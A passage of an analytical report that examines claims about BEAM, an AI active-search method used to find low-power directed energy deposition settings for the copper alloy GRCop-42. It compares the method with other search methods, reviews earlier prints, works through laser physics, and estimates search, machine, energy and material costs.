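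A stronger beam may also have contributed to the success at 950 watts, because the project aimed to print below 900 watts and the experts may have run many of their trials at low power. It could not explain the successes at 500 to 700 watts unless the experts had used even less power.

Credit is also hard to assign within BEAM's own trials. The model probably contributed least to the first success, when it had only failures to learn from, and more to later ones if the team carried results over from one power to the next. The feed rate at 500 watts was off the grid, so a person may have adjusted it.

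BEAM probably helped, but mostly in combination with the experts' knowledge. Plausibly, the experts' limits removed most of the hopeless candidates, while BEAM tried speeds the experts would have avoided and returned to settings that had worked. The published results are equally consistent with BEAM supplying most of the successes and with it saving only a few trials.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

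The team ran no parallel trials with configurations chosen at random, spread evenly over the search space or picked by experts. Such trials would need the same laser power, the same list of candidates and the same budget as BEAM. Each of the following comparisons would answer a different question:

| Way of choosing configurations | What a comparison with BEAM would measure |
|---|---|
| Random draws from the same candidates | The value of the algorithm beyond the experts' limits |
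| Latin hypercube sampling | The value of learning from results, beyond spreading trials evenly |
| The highest estimate from the same model | The value of looking ahead |
| Materials scientists who know all earlier results | The value of the algorithm over expert judgement |

The operators should print samples from all the groups in random order during the same weeks, so that practice and changes in the machine affect every group equally. Whoever judges the prints should not know which method chose them, and should write down in advance what counts as a success. Each group should use its full budget even after a success. The trials within one adaptive search depend on one another, so the team would also have to repeat whole searches and count each search as one observation.

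Comparing the AI with random choice would be expensive. Even if the prints were independent, it would take about 140 prints per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 15 percent and 5 percent. Fadhel and colleagues put the cost of a run at $500 to $1,000, so the two groups would cost between $140,000 and $280,000. If random choice worked only 1 percent of the time, about 60 prints per group would be enough.

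A smaller experiment would still be informative. The team could print 40 random picks from BEAM's list of candidates, ten at each power. If all 40 failed, Fisher's test against BEAM's six successes would again give a p-value of about 0.026, but this time both groups would share the same limits. If two worked, the p-value would be 0.26, and there would be little reason to credit the algorithm with more than a modest advantage. The operators would be more skilled now than when they printed BEAM's picks, which would favour the random picks and make a clear win for BEAM more convincing.

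Publishing the settings and results of every trial would take almost no effort. Readers could then see which powers and base thicknesses the experts had used, and whether the experts' 37 configurations fell outside the band that contains all six successes. They could also see whether BEAM's choices improved as results came in.

### How active search performs on known data

Databases with known answers provide better evidence for the search method, because researchers can rerun a search many times with different rules. Jiang and colleagues compared their look-ahead rule, which BEAM uses, with the greedy rule and with a simple mixture that makes half its picks at random and half greedily. The figures below for purely random choice are calculated from the share of targets in each database.

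| Search | Trials | Random | Half random, half greedy | Greedy | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallic glasses | 100 | 4 | 48.6 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Metallic glasses | 500 | 20 | 243 | 450 | 466 |
| Papers from one conference | 500 | 28 | 104 | 141 | 189 |
| Active drug compounds | 500 | Under 8 | 189 | 289 | 303 |
| The same compounds, described by other features | 500 | Under 8 | 170 | 255 | 276 |

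Using a model to choose trials helped enormously, but looking ahead usually added little. With 500 trials, the look-ahead rule found 34 percent more conference papers than the greedy rule, but only about 4 percent more metallic glasses and 5 to 8 percent more drug compounds. This suggests that the much simpler greedy rule might have done nearly as well in the WSU project.

Learning during the search was also more effective than collecting a large random sample first. Jiang and colleagues labelled about 5,000 randomly chosen compounds, trained the same kind of model on them and then picked the 500 most promising of the rest. This found 189 active compounds on average, compared with 303 for a search that started from one known active compound and ran only 500 trials.

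The university said that BEAM explored "uncertain areas that could improve the AI model". Jiang and colleagues also tested a rule that does this literally, filling part of each batch with the candidates whose results were hardest to predict and the rest with the most promising ones. Seeking out uncertainty for its own sake did not help here. On ten of the drug problems, in batches of five, the rule found 258 active compounds even with the best mix of the two, compared with 268 for the greedy rule and 301 for the best look-ahead method.

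*Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) extends the rule to searches that combine cheap, less reliable tests with expensive ones, and describes the original rule as outperforming various baselines "by a large margin". That description fits the results in the conference papers but overstates those for metallic glasses. The extension would suit metal printing, where a small test block could serve as the cheap test and a machined cylinder as the expensive one. Nguyen and colleagues still treated the original rule as the state of the art in 2024.

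Every search in the table began with one known success, so these benchmarks support the part of BEAM's task that was probably easier, which was finding more successes after the first. This can be simple once a search has found a good region. In the 100-trial search for metallic glasses, the half-random rule's 50 random picks would have found about two, which means that its 50 greedy picks found nearly 47.

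Finding the first success can take much longer. Random picking would take about 25 trials on average to find the first metallic glass, and 70 to 500 to find the first active compound, depending on the drug target. The WSU team had planned only ten trials at each power.

Jiang and colleagues tested no budget smaller than 100 trials. With a budget of 500, their rule found fewer conference papers than the greedy rule for roughly the first 80 trials, because it was still exploring, and in the drug searches its advantage appeared only after about 200 trials. With a budget of ten, the rule explores less, so it would not simply fall behind in the same way. But the benchmarks do not show whether looking ahead improves a search this short.

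### Other studies of machine learning and printer settings

Experiments on real printers are rarer than tests on databases, and few compare more than one way of choosing which configurations to print. Researchers at Wroclaw University of Science and Technology made such a comparison, printing 180 samples of AZ31, a magnesium alloy, by L-PBF. *Impact of Initialization Strategies on Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares two algorithms and three ways of choosing their 20 starting configurations. Each algorithm then proposed three batches of ten from 1,980 possible configurations, with the goal of printing dense metal quickly.

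The starting set mattered a great deal. Both algorithms reached their best combined scores from configurations in an earlier factorial experiment, a classical design that tests balanced combinations of low, middle and high values. The researchers concluded that, in a restricted space like theirs, the algorithms mainly confirmed and refined a good starting set and did not find dramatically better settings. They also found that the algorithms proposed duplicates, which made the search less varied.

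This result makes the experts' contribution to the WSU project look more important. It isn't conclusive, because the Wroclaw team ran each combination of algorithm and starting set only once, and all six searches continued with an algorithm. Continuing some searches at random or with experts choosing the settings would have shown what the algorithms added. The WSU team also started from failures only, so BEAM had no good starting set to refine.

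Bayesian optimization, which Fadhel and colleagues rejected for their problem, has worked with much less starting data. *Bayesian optimization for laser powder bed fusion of defect-free AA2024*, a study with authors at the Leibniz Institute for Solid State and Materials Research in Dresden, started with five configurations and produced dense parts in a difficult aluminium alloy. An algorithm that uses density measurements can learn from a print that is nearly good enough, whereas BEAM records the same print as 0.

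The Dresden result also conflicts with the outlook in the WSU paper, which lists the same alloy, as Al2024, among those that regular metal printers cannot process because their lasers are too weak. That claim is wrong, at least for L-PBF. Such alloys are usually hard to print because they crack as they solidify, and searching for low-power settings would not necessarily solve that.

A third project tested whether one method could work for different metals. *Knowledge Guided AI Designs Stronger, More Printable Metal Alloys* (Stevenson, 2026) describes how a team led by Northeastern University in China developed a system that chooses an alloy's composition and printing settings together. The researchers gave the system a map of known relationships between composition, processing and properties, so it did not have to learn everything from a small dataset.

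Using data from 142 samples of five nickel alloys made by DED, the system proposed a new nickel alloy. Defects covered 0.037 to 0.133 percent of the area in the printed samples, and the metal had a tensile strength of 1,307 megapascals. The team then applied the same method to aluminium alloys and L-PBF, using 163 samples from the literature, and obtained a new alloy that printed at 99.96 percent density. Stevenson points out that a method that works once may suit only one dataset, and takes the second success as a sign that this method is more general. Two cases are few, and they do not show how well simpler methods would have done, but they test generality more directly than trying four laser powers with one alloy.

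### From four laser powers to other alloys

Fadhel and colleagues report that BEAM found a working configuration within ten trials at each of four laser powers, and say this gives "reasonable confidence" that it will be effective in other uses. WSU Insider writes more cautiously that the approach "could be adapted" to other alloys and printing systems.

The searches at four powers are a weak basis for the paper's inference because they are best treated as one case. All four used the same alloy, machine, base metal, operators and expert limits, and probably the same 37 failures. If GRCop-42 is easier to print than the experts had thought, that would have helped all four searches.

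Even four independent successes would leave a lot of room for doubt, because a method with a 47 percent success rate would succeed four times in a row about 5 percent of the time. The paper has even less evidence about other alloys, because the team tested none.

Whether BEAM would work for another alloy depends mainly on what share of the candidate settings work. Ten random picks have an 80 percent chance of including a success if 15 percent of the candidates work, but only about a 10 percent chance if 1 percent do. BEAM can do little better than random picks until it has a first success. It would therefore look effective when experts know an alloy well enough to exclude most bad settings, but could easily fail on an alloy that nobody understands.

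The requirement that similar settings give similar results is less worrying. It follows from the physics of melting metal and should hold for most alloys and printers, at least away from the boundary between success and failure. This makes it reasonable to try BEAM on other alloys and printers, and is also a reason to expect other methods that learn from past trials to work there.

The results for GRCop-42 on one printer are of little use for another alloy or machine, so a new user would have to start the search again. More elaborate systems have the same limitation. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an AI agent that answers questions about L-PBF settings in ordinary language, but the models behind it take only laser power and scan speed as inputs. The machine, powder size, beam width and track spacing are all fixed, and changing any of them could require new data.

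Garnett, Jiang and their co-authors tested active search on drug compounds years before the WSU team adapted it to metal printing, so the suggestion that BEAM's techniques could be useful in drug discovery reverses the order of events. The earlier tests covered 120 kinds of biological activity with two descriptions of each compound, making 240 search problems, each repeated 20 times. They used databases, where looking up a result requires no new experiment and always gives the same answer. The WSU project adds an example from a laboratory, where each trial takes time and money and the result may be uncertain, but it provides no new evidence about drugs.

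## Whether 500 watts was a first, and which printers can print the alloy

WSU Insider wrote in August 2026 that the team "successfully printed the alloy at 500 watts for the first time." This could mean that nobody had done so before, or only that the WSU team had not. In September, the trade magazine Aerospace Testing International took the stronger meaning and reported "the first successful print of GRCop-42 at 500W of laser power." Neither publication mentioned DED, so readers would naturally assume the claim covered every kind of metal printer.

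Fadhel and colleagues describe printing the alloy below 1,000 watts as "a big open problem". They say they are the first to make this possible on "readily available infrared laser platforms", though their closing summary refers only to directed energy deposition (DED). They also say that more than 90 percent of printers on the market have lasers of 500 to 1,000 watts. Doppa applied this figure to the alloy, telling WSU Insider that 90 percent of commercial printers cannot print it.

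The claim that 500 watts was a first is wrong by more than seven years for L-PBF. It is close to right for DED, although another group had already printed thin deposits of GRCop-42 at powers above and below 500 watts.

### L-PBF with 400 watts in 2018

NASA's engineers developed their settings for GRCop-42 on an L-PBF printer that could not reach 500 watts, a 2012 Concept Laser M2 with a 400-watt laser. Cooper, Lydon and colleagues (2018) described the work in a technical memorandum that December, and the trade article *3D Printing GRCop-42* summarizes it.

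The team printed 25 small blocks to map how porosity depended on the beam's power and speed. They cut the blocks open, polished them, photographed them under a microscope and measured the pores with software. The blocks that received the most energy got too hot and heated the powder around them, while those that received the least did not melt completely. Some settings between these extremes gave a density above 98 percent.

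The range of good settings had clear limits. When the team pulled 25 test specimens apart, four stretched too little before breaking, and their settings matched those that had left the most and largest pores. But the good settings were reliable enough that NASA went on to print and fire whole combustion chambers. NASA's archive lists the memorandum as public, so other owners of 400-watt machines could learn from it.

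Nikon SLM Solutions, a printer manufacturer, later worked with NASA to develop settings for printing the alloy on its SLM 280 2.0, which has two lasers rated at 700 watts each. The settings may use less than the rated power. According to 3D Printing Industry, parts made with these settings are at least 99.94 percent dense.

A much weaker laser has failed to print dense GRCop-42. In *Understanding the Microstructure of Mixing in Inconel-GRCop-42 Interface* (2026), researchers at Oregon State University used an L-PBF printer with a maximum power of 220 watts. It printed dense Inconel 625 at 190 watts, but when they printed GRCop-42 on top of the Inconel at three powers and four speeds, all twelve samples were porous. Below 160 watts, the powder did not bond at all. HIP did not close the pores, perhaps because they were open to the surface.

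The minimum power for L-PBF therefore seems to be between about 200 and 400 watts, although a different beam width or layer thickness could shift it. Either way, 500 watts is not a low power for printing GRCop-42 by this process.

### Why watts do not compare across processes

A laser's wattage is the total power of its beam, whatever the size of the spot that the beam hits. Take a 400-watt L-PBF beam with a spot 0.1 millimetres across, a common width for such machines. The area of the spot is π × 0.05², or 0.0079 square millimetres, so the power density is

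400 / 0.0079 ≈ 51,000 watts per square millimetre.

Preis and colleagues used a spot 0.9 millimetres across for DED. If the WSU spot was about 1 millimetre across, the power density at 500 watts was

500 / 0.785 ≈ 640 watts per square millimetre.

The DED laser is a quarter more powerful, but its beam is 80 times less concentrated.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in temperature, because heat escapes sideways from a small spot more easily than from a large one. Suppose that a beam heats a circle of radius a evenly on a thick block and stays there. The centre of the circle settles at a temperature above that of the block by

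ΔT = P / (πak),

where P is the absorbed power and k the thermal conductivity. The temperature depends on power divided by width, not by area, so the L-PBF beam heats the metal about eight times as much as the DED beam.

The table applies this formula to six prints, assuming that GRCop-42 absorbs 30 percent of the light and has a conductivity of 330 watts per metre per degree. The spot widths for NASA and WSU are also assumptions.

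| Print | Laser power (W) | Spot width (mm) | Power density (kW/mm²) | Estimated heating of a cold block (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-PBF, Oregon State | 220 | 0.04 | 175 | 3,200 | Porous |
| L-PBF, NASA | Up to 400 | 0.1 | Up to 51 | Up to 2,300 | Over 98% dense at the best settings |
| DED, Preis and colleagues | 400 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 260 | Layers fused, cracks near the Inconel |
| DED, Preis and colleagues | 800 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 510 | No cracks |
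| DED, Fadhel and colleagues | 500 | 1 | 0.64 | 290 | Judged successful |
| DED, Liu and colleagues | 2,000 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 360 | 99.7% dense |

Copper at room temperature has to warm by about 1,060 degrees to melt. By this estimate, both L-PBF beams could easily melt a cold block, but none of the DED beams could, not even the 2,000-watt one. The DED prints did melt, probably because their blocks were hot from earlier passes, the steel or Inconel underneath slowed the loss of heat, and the beam warmed the powder before it landed.

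The DED beam also stays much longer over each point. At the speed of the 500-watt WSU print, a spot 1 millimetre wide takes 0.24 seconds to pass a point, long enough for heat to spread roughly 4 millimetres through GRCop-42. In the Oregon State L-PBF prints, the beam passed in at most 0.2 milliseconds and the heat spread little more than a tenth of a millimetre. An L-PBF laser can therefore melt a tiny amount of metal while the rest of the part stays fairly cool, but a DED laser has to warm much of a small sample before any of it melts.

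The Oregon State samples show that concentrating the beam does not solve every problem. The beam used for them was more than three times as concentrated as the one assumed for NASA. The centre of the spot was certainly hot enough, although the estimate of 3,200 degrees must be too high, because copper boils at about 2,560 °C. The problem was probably that too little of the surrounding metal melted. The Rosenthal equation gives a melted radius of about 0.03 millimetres for the 66 watts absorbed from a 220-watt beam. The layers were 0.025 millimetres thick and the typical powder grain was 0.036 millimetres across, so the beam could barely melt through one layer into the next. For a 160-watt beam, the estimated radius is 0.022 millimetres, less than the thickness of a layer. For a 400-watt beam, it is 0.055 millimetres.

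Because total power and spot width both matter, wattage alone is a poor basis for claiming a record. Printing GRCop-42 at 500 watts is plausible in L-PBF but surprising in DED.

### Earlier DED prints at low power

Preis and colleagues published their DED prints, including the crack-free one at 800 watts, in April 2024, nearly two years before the WSU preprint. They used a Meltio M450, a commercial printer that focuses six 200-watt lasers on one spot. They also printed plain GRCop-42 at 800 watts and milled it flat to use as a base for Inconel.

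Researchers had therefore already printed the alloy below 1,000 watts, even with DED. Fadhel and colleagues' claim that there was no "well-established process window" below 900 watts is better supported, since a few samples from one laboratory do not establish one.

Five hundred watts may not have been a first, because Oregon State had printed at 400. The copper layers fused at 400 watts, with cracks only near the Inconel. That result is even more impressive in one respect, because the Oregon State team kept the build plate at 16 °C, which makes the metal harder to melt. The WSU team printed without pauses, which probably let the block heat up.

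A tall, solid block printed at 500 watts, as the WSU team claims, would be a real advance on the 400-watt prints for two reasons. First, the 400-watt prints had only six layers and stood less than 1.5 millimetres high, so the Inconel underneath would have helped to keep all of the copper warm. Second, pillars began to form only partway up some of the failed WSU blocks, and prints as thin as the 400-watt ones could not have revealed that problem.

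Fadhel and colleagues published only the settings of their 500-watt print, not its height or a picture. If cracks visible under a microscope rule out the 400-watt prints, the 500-watt print hasn't yet been shown to be free of them. The 400-watt prints arguably count too if a print only has to look solid.

Some earlier work is hard to compare with the WSU team's because its laser power is uncertain. Iams and colleagues joined the same two alloys, GRCop-42 and Inconel 718, by laser DED in 2023, but their abstract gives no wattage. Mahtabi and colleagues tested DED specimens made on an RPMI 222, an infrared-laser machine, and refer readers to other papers for the manufacturing details.

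The WSU laboratory had also printed a similar pair of metals. In *Additive manufacturing of Inconel 718—Copper alloy bimetallic structure* (2018), Onuike, Heer and Bandyopadhyay combined Inconel 718 with GRCop-84 using a form of DED called laser engineered net shaping. The thermal diffusivity of the combined structure, which measures how fast heat spreads through it, was about 250 percent higher than that of pure Inconel. According to the paper's highlights, the processing succeeded because of a layer of graded composition and "high laser energy input", but they do not give the laser's power. Moving the head slowly also raises the energy input, so the laser was not necessarily powerful.

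That combination was probably easier to melt than pure GRCop-42, because GRCop-84 and a graded layer containing nickel both conduct heat less well. That difference may help explain the group's 37 later failures. If the 2018 laser had 1,000 watts or less, low-power DED of a GRCop alloy predated the university's announcement by eight years.

The usual power for the alloy is also lower than the 2,000 to 4,000 watts that Fadhel and colleagues give without citing a source. In published DED studies, the South Dakota group printed thin walls with less than 0.1 percent porosity at 1,300 to 1,375 watts, Liu and colleagues got their best result at 2,000 watts, and Preis and colleagues got theirs at 800 watts. Industrial users may well prefer stronger lasers because they can melt more metal per hour, but that preference does not set a minimum power.

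The WSU team may be the first to have built more than a thin deposit of GRCop-42 by DED with as little as 500 watts. That is a respectable result, but a much smaller one than printing the alloy at that power for the first time. The exact figure is also partly due to chance, because the Oregon State group raised the power in steps of 200 watts and so went from 400 to 600 without trying 500.

### Where the 90 percent comes from

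The figure of 90 percent appears in three forms, which differ in meaning:

| Source | What the 90 percent refers to |
|---|---|
| Fadhel and colleagues, on their goals | Printers on the market that have lasers of 500 to 1,000 watts |
| Fadhel and colleagues, on their results | Printers that can now print GRCop-42 for the first time |
| Doppa, in WSU Insider | Commercial printers that cannot print GRCop-42 |

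Only the statement about laser power is a claim about the market that someone could check, and the paper cites no survey or sales figures for it. The paper also doesn't specify which printers the 90 percent covers. The figure could refer to models on sale, machines sold last year or machines in use, and to DED alone or to all laser printing of metal. It can hardly refer to all commercial 3D printers, because most of those print plastic.

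Even the power range looks doubtful if L-PBF machines count. NASA's M2 has 400 watts and the small Oregon State printer has 220, both below the range. A handful of machines cannot represent the whole market, but 200- and 400-watt lasers are common in L-PBF. If more than a tenth of the printers on the market have such lasers, the figure is wrong as written.

In the other two statements, Fadhel and colleagues infer that over 90 percent of printers could not print GRCop-42, because most people print it with 2,000 watts or more and those printers have much less. That doesn't follow, because people may use more power than the alloy needs. Nikon's 700-watt machines, which are within the range of 500 to 1,000 watts, print GRCop-42 at nearly full density, and NASA's machine did so with less power.

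The new settings are also of no use to L-PBF owners. Two of the five, the powder feed rate and the gas flow, have no equivalent in a machine without a powder stream. The fastest WSU scan speed was 1,600 millimetres per minute, or about 27 millimetres per second. The Oregon State researchers moved their L-PBF beam at 200 to 1,100 millimetres per second. The thinnest layer among the six WSU successes is more than four times as thick as the Oregon State layers.

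So the share of printers that could benefit cannot exceed the share that use powder-fed DED. If one in ten laser metal printers used it, for example, the settings could help at most 10 percent, and fewer after excluding machines with more than 1,000 watts, which had less need of help. The true share may be higher or lower, but for 90 percent to benefit, nearly every metal printer would have to be a low-power DED machine.

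A printer also needs more than laser power. NASA chose the M2 partly because its sealed glovebox and inert-gas build chamber suit copper powder. A printer with the right laser might still produce poor metal if its chamber leaks.

WSU Insider's own wording is more cautious than its quotation from Doppa. The article opens by saying that the findings "could someday allow" printing on widely available commercial equipment. That is a fair description for DED machines of 500 to 1,000 watts. But universities and small companies with a 400-watt L-PBF printer have had a way to print the alloy since 2018, although they may lack the powder, the experience or a good set of parameters.

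### Taking settings from one machine to another

Owners of a low-power DED machine would still have to adapt the WSU settings, which include neither a feed rate in grams nor a spot width. The spot width could decide whether the recipe works at all, because the power needed to heat copper to a similar temperature rises roughly in proportion to it. If the WSU spot is 1 millimetre across, a machine with a 2-millimetre spot would need 1,000 watts to match it, and one with the 3.2-millimetre spot that Liu and colleagues used would need 1,600. Their print at 1,500 watts did fuse poorly. Two printers with 500-watt lasers may therefore differ greatly in what they can do with copper, which is another reason to distrust a market figure based on watts.

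Experience with L-PBF suggests that adapting settings is routine but takes work. Mahtabi and colleagues obtained eight groups of L-PBF GRCop-42 samples from different vendors, who were told to follow best practice and used their own proprietary methods. Similar parts can evidently be made with different settings. A company that buys a printer can often buy settings with it, but it cannot assume that a competitor's settings will work.

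Settings transfer more easily between machines from the same manufacturer. Nikon SLM Solutions worked out how settings on its SLM 280 correspond to those on the much larger NXG XII 600, and it applies the same approach to GRCop-42. Customers can run cheap experiments on the smaller machine before moving to the larger one. Although the company knows the optics of both printers, it still expects to adjust the settings because the larger machine has more laser power and can widen its laser spot.

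Someone who wanted to repeat the WSU prints could similarly measure the width of both beams and how much of the powder lands in the part, convert the feed rates to grams per minute, and then match the power per millimetre of width and the balance of powder against volume. This should give a reasonable starting point, and a few trials from there might be enough. The temperature of the block would be harder to match, because it depends on the size of the part, the plate and the Inconel base, and on how long the laser pauses between passes. Settings that work for a small cylinder may overheat a narrower part or fail to fuse a wider one.

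### Green lasers

Another way to print copper alloys with modest power is to change the colour of the light. Green lasers for metal printing emit at about 515 nanometres, half the wavelength of the usual infrared ones, and copper absorbs far more of their light. By the absorptivities measured for pure copper, a 500-watt beam would deliver the following:

| Surface | Absorbed from infrared (W) | Absorbed from green (W) |
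|---|---|---|
| Solid copper | About 25 | 200–300 |
| Copper powder | 135–160 | 360–385 |

An infrared laser would need roughly 1,100 to 1,400 watts to put as much power into the powder as a 500-watt green laser, and 4,000 to 6,000 watts to put as much into solid metal. The green laser's advantage is smaller in L-PBF, where powder covers the surface.

Gruber and colleagues printed dense pure copper with a green L-PBF laser. This suggests that a similar machine could print GRCop-42 once someone finds the settings, because the alloy reflects about as much light as pure copper and conducts heat less well. Fadhel and colleagues are therefore right to limit their claim to infrared lasers, but the university's release leaves out that limit.

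Green light does not reduce heat conduction, however. Even 385 absorbed watts in a spot 1 millimetre wide would warm a thick, cold block of GRCop-42 by only about 740 degrees, which is not enough to melt it. A 500-watt green DED machine would still depend on a warm block or a poorly conducting base, though less than the WSU machine did. In L-PBF, where the spot is narrow enough for infrared light to melt the alloy, a green laser would mainly make the process less sensitive to variations in conditions.

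## What would become cheaper, and by how much

WSU Insider calls the team's result a "less expensive way" to print GRCop-42. This could refer to the cost of finding the settings, buying a machine or making a part. The search may have cost less than ordinary trial and error, and a laboratory that already owns a 1,000-watt DED machine might not need to buy a more powerful one. But a part made at 500 watts would probably cost more than one made at higher power, because it takes so much longer to print.

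### Finding the settings

Fadhel and colleagues put the cost of one run on their machine at $500 to $1,000, including setup and post-processing. A full laboratory analysis adds about $500 per sample. If the team ran all 40 trials and analysed every sample fully, the search cost $40,000 to $60,000. They estimate that the cost of the usual trial and error "can easily exceed $100,000".

The two sums may not cover the same work, so the apparent saving of at least $40,000 is uncertain. At $1,000 to $1,500 per trial, $100,000 pays for 67 to 100 trials, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials behind its estimate. BEAM also started from the materials group's 37 failures, which would have cost another $37,000 to $55,500 at the same rates. All 77 trials would have cost $77,000 to $115,500, so the whole project may have cost about as much as the paper's estimate for trial and error.

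The actual cost was probably lower, because the team hardly had time to analyse every sample fully. Without laboratory analysis, forty runs would cost $20,000 to $40,000, and ten runs, the fewest consistent with the results, would cost $5,000 to $10,000. These figures presumably exclude the time the computer scientists spent developing the method.

Metal accounts for very little of the cost. Fadhel and colleagues price GRCop-42 powder at about $300 per kilogram, so a solid two-centimetre cube contains about $21 worth. A better search saves money mainly by reducing the number of runs, each of which takes machine and operator time.

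A manufacturer pays for the search only once. A $50,000 search adds $5,000 to the cost of each part if the manufacturer makes ten, but only $50 if it makes a thousand. Other laboratories can start from the published settings, though they would still have to adapt them. Ten fully analysed trials would cost them $10,000 to $15,000.

### Buying a machine

FormAlloy, which made the WSU printer, launched its X-Series of DED machines in 2018. TCT Magazine reported a starting price of $200,000, while *The Formalloy X-Series 3D Metal Printer* (Stevenson, 2018) gave $250,000 for the base model. Five axes and an inert chamber, both of which the WSU machine has, cost extra, as did a stronger laser. *Cost Estimation Model for the Directed Energy Deposition Process* (Santos, 2018), a dissertation from Porto, assumes a price of €700,000 for a DED machine modeled on one with a 1,000-watt laser.

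Machines with 2,000- to 4,000-watt lasers are harder to price, partly because laboratories often have them built to order. Engineers at Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL) designed one with a 3,000-watt laser, a protective enclosure, a glovebox, a six-axis robot, a two-axis positioner, four powder feeders, a chiller and a gas purifier. A weaker laser would reduce the cost of the laser and perhaps the chiller, but the rest would cost about the same. A first-time buyer would therefore probably save only a modest part of the total. The saving could easily be smaller than the price differences among 1,000-watt machines.

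The saving is much larger for a laboratory that already has a 1,000-watt DED machine and would otherwise have to buy a second one. It could avoid spending several hundred thousand dollars. But a laboratory that needs only a few parts might spend less by ordering them from one of the companies that already print GRCop-42 by L-PBF.

Another option is a blue laser, because copper absorbs blue light far better than infrared. Khandpur and colleagues thought these lasers too costly in 2024, but at least one machine now costs about as much as an infrared printer. MatterHackers' *Meltio M600 Wire-Laser Metal 3D Printer*, a retailer's listing, gives a price of $296,230 in December 2026 for a DED machine with 1,000 watts of blue light. The listing includes copper among the metals the M600 can print, but describes it as still under development for the M450, the infrared model that Preis and colleagues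 used. However, the M600 melts wire, so a buyer would first have to find GRCop-42 wire.

### How slowly the 500-watt setting builds

The volume of metal that a DED machine can add each minute is the scan speed multiplied by the layer height and the spacing between tracks. At 500 watts, with tracks 1 millimetre apart, this is

250 × 0.3 × 1 = 75 cubic millimetres per minute,

or 4.5 cubic centimetres an hour. That is roughly 40 grams of GRCop-42, so a kilogram would take about 25 hours. The true rate must be lower, because 1 millimetre is the widest spacing the team allowed and the head loses time when it turns.

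The table gives the same estimate for all six successful settings. The machine cost uses Santos's rate of €32.20 an hour, which spreads €700,000 over five years of 5,000 hours each (€28 an hour) and adds 15 percent for overheads.

| Laser power and layer height | Build rate (cm³/h) | Hours per kg | Laser light (kWh/kg) | Machine time (€/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 W, 0.20 mm | 9.0 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 407 |
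| 700 W, 0.11 mm | 10.6 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 347 |
| 600 W, 0.49 mm | 47.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 78 |
| 600 W, 0.17 mm | 15.8 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 231 |
| 600 W, 0.11 mm | 10.6 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 347 |
| 500 W, 0.30 mm | 4.5 | 25.3 | 12.6 | 813 |

The 500-watt setting is the slowest of the six. It is much slower than the typical DED rate of 25 cubic centimetres an hour and no faster than L-PBF, so it loses the speed that is one of the main reasons to use DED. Only the 600-watt setting with very thick layers exceeds the typical DED rate. That setting would be by far the most valuable of the six to a manufacturer, but its success is also the hardest to explain.

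Machine time costs more than twice as much per kilogram at 500 watts as at 700 watts. The amount depends heavily on the printer's price and how much it is used. For a $250,000 printer, the same calculation gives $11.50 an hour and about $290 per kilogram. A laboratory that used Santos's printer for only 1,000 hours a year would pay five times as much per hour as the table assumes.

A more powerful machine can cost more per hour and still make cheaper parts. If a 2,000-watt printer deposited GRCop-42 at the typical DED rate of 25 cubic centimetres an hour, it would need about 4.5 hours per kilogram. The WSU machine's 500-watt setting would then be cheaper only if the 2,000-watt printer cost more than five times as much per hour. NASA's work with another alloy also suggests that low power means slow building. *Process Development and Hot-fire Testing of Additively Manufactured NASA HR-1* (Gradl,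 Teasley and colleagues, 2021) describes the 350-watt DED setting used for that alloy as having a low deposition rate.

The slow rate matters less to someone who needs one small part. A 200-gram test piece would take about five hours at 500 watts, and setting up the machine might well cost more than running it. Sæterbø, Solvang and Pourhejazy (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Additive Manufacturing Alternatives for Producing Steel Parts*, found that fixed costs such as set-up could dominate in L-PBF. They estimated that a small steel gripper would cost 8,205 Norwegian kroner if printed alone but 3,195 in a batch of ten. Suppliers quoted between 5,624 and 7,296 kroner to machine it conventionally, so printing was cheaper only in the batch.

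### How much electricity low power saves

Lower laser power "could reduce energy use", according to WSU Insider, and consumption should be lower "per build", according to the paper. If a laser turns a third of its electricity into light, a 500-watt beam uses 4.5 kilowatt-hours less electricity each hour than a 2,000-watt beam. That saves about €0.54 an hour at the €0.12 per kilowatt-hour that Santos assumes for industrial users in Italy.

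The saving can disappear over a whole part. Of the six WSU settings, the 500-watt one uses the most laser light per kilogram, slightly more than the 950-watt one. A 2,000-watt machine would use less light per kilogram than either if it built faster than about 19 cubic centimetres an hour. At 25 cubic centimetres an hour, its laser would need about 27 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of metal, compared with 38 for the WSU laser at 500 watts, a difference of a little over one euro per kilogram.

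The rest of the machine may use more electricity than the laser. Santos cites a measurement of 292 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for an entire DED system with a 500-watt laser, which would cost about €35. He doubles this figure for a 1,000-watt machine, which is probably too high because the chiller, motors and controls don't all draw twice the power when the laser does. But they run for the whole print, so a slower setting increases the electricity they use.

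Argon costs more than electricity at these rates. A flow of 7 litres a minute for 25 hours uses about 10.6 cubic metres. At Santos's price of €7.50 per cubic metre, that comes to €80 per kilogram of metal. Filling the machine's chamber takes additional argon. Shortening the print would save more than reducing the electricity bill could.

### Powder, finishing and inspection

At $300 per kilogram, the powder costs far more than the electricity. The cost per kilogram of finished metal depends on how much of the spray lands in the melt pool. If the operator cannot reuse the powder that misses, a kilogram of printed metal needs $333 worth of powder when 90 percent lands in the pool and $1,000 worth when 30 percent does. Aiming the spray better could therefore save hundreds of dollars per kilogram, but Fadhel and colleagues do not report what share their machine captured.

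Reusing stray powder may be difficult. The machine sprays Inconel 718 and GRCop-42 in the same chamber, so the leftovers can mix, and even a little nickel from the Inconel would spoil the copper alloy's conductivity. The Inconel base also adds cost, since its powder is about $200 per kilogram and it takes time to print.

A finished engine part also needs machining, inspection and often HIP. HIP costs the same whatever laser made the part, and an inspector must check the same dimensions and look for the same pores. Sellers' figures for printing can leave these steps out. *Meltio M600*, a page by the reseller 3DGBIRE, advertises a "print cost" of £587 for a 6.4-kilogram combustion chamber of Inconel 718 and copper. At the powder prices in the WSU paper, that much metal alone would cost $1,280 to $1,920, so the advertised figure must be based on cheaper material and can't be used to estimate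 the price of a GRCop-42 chamber.

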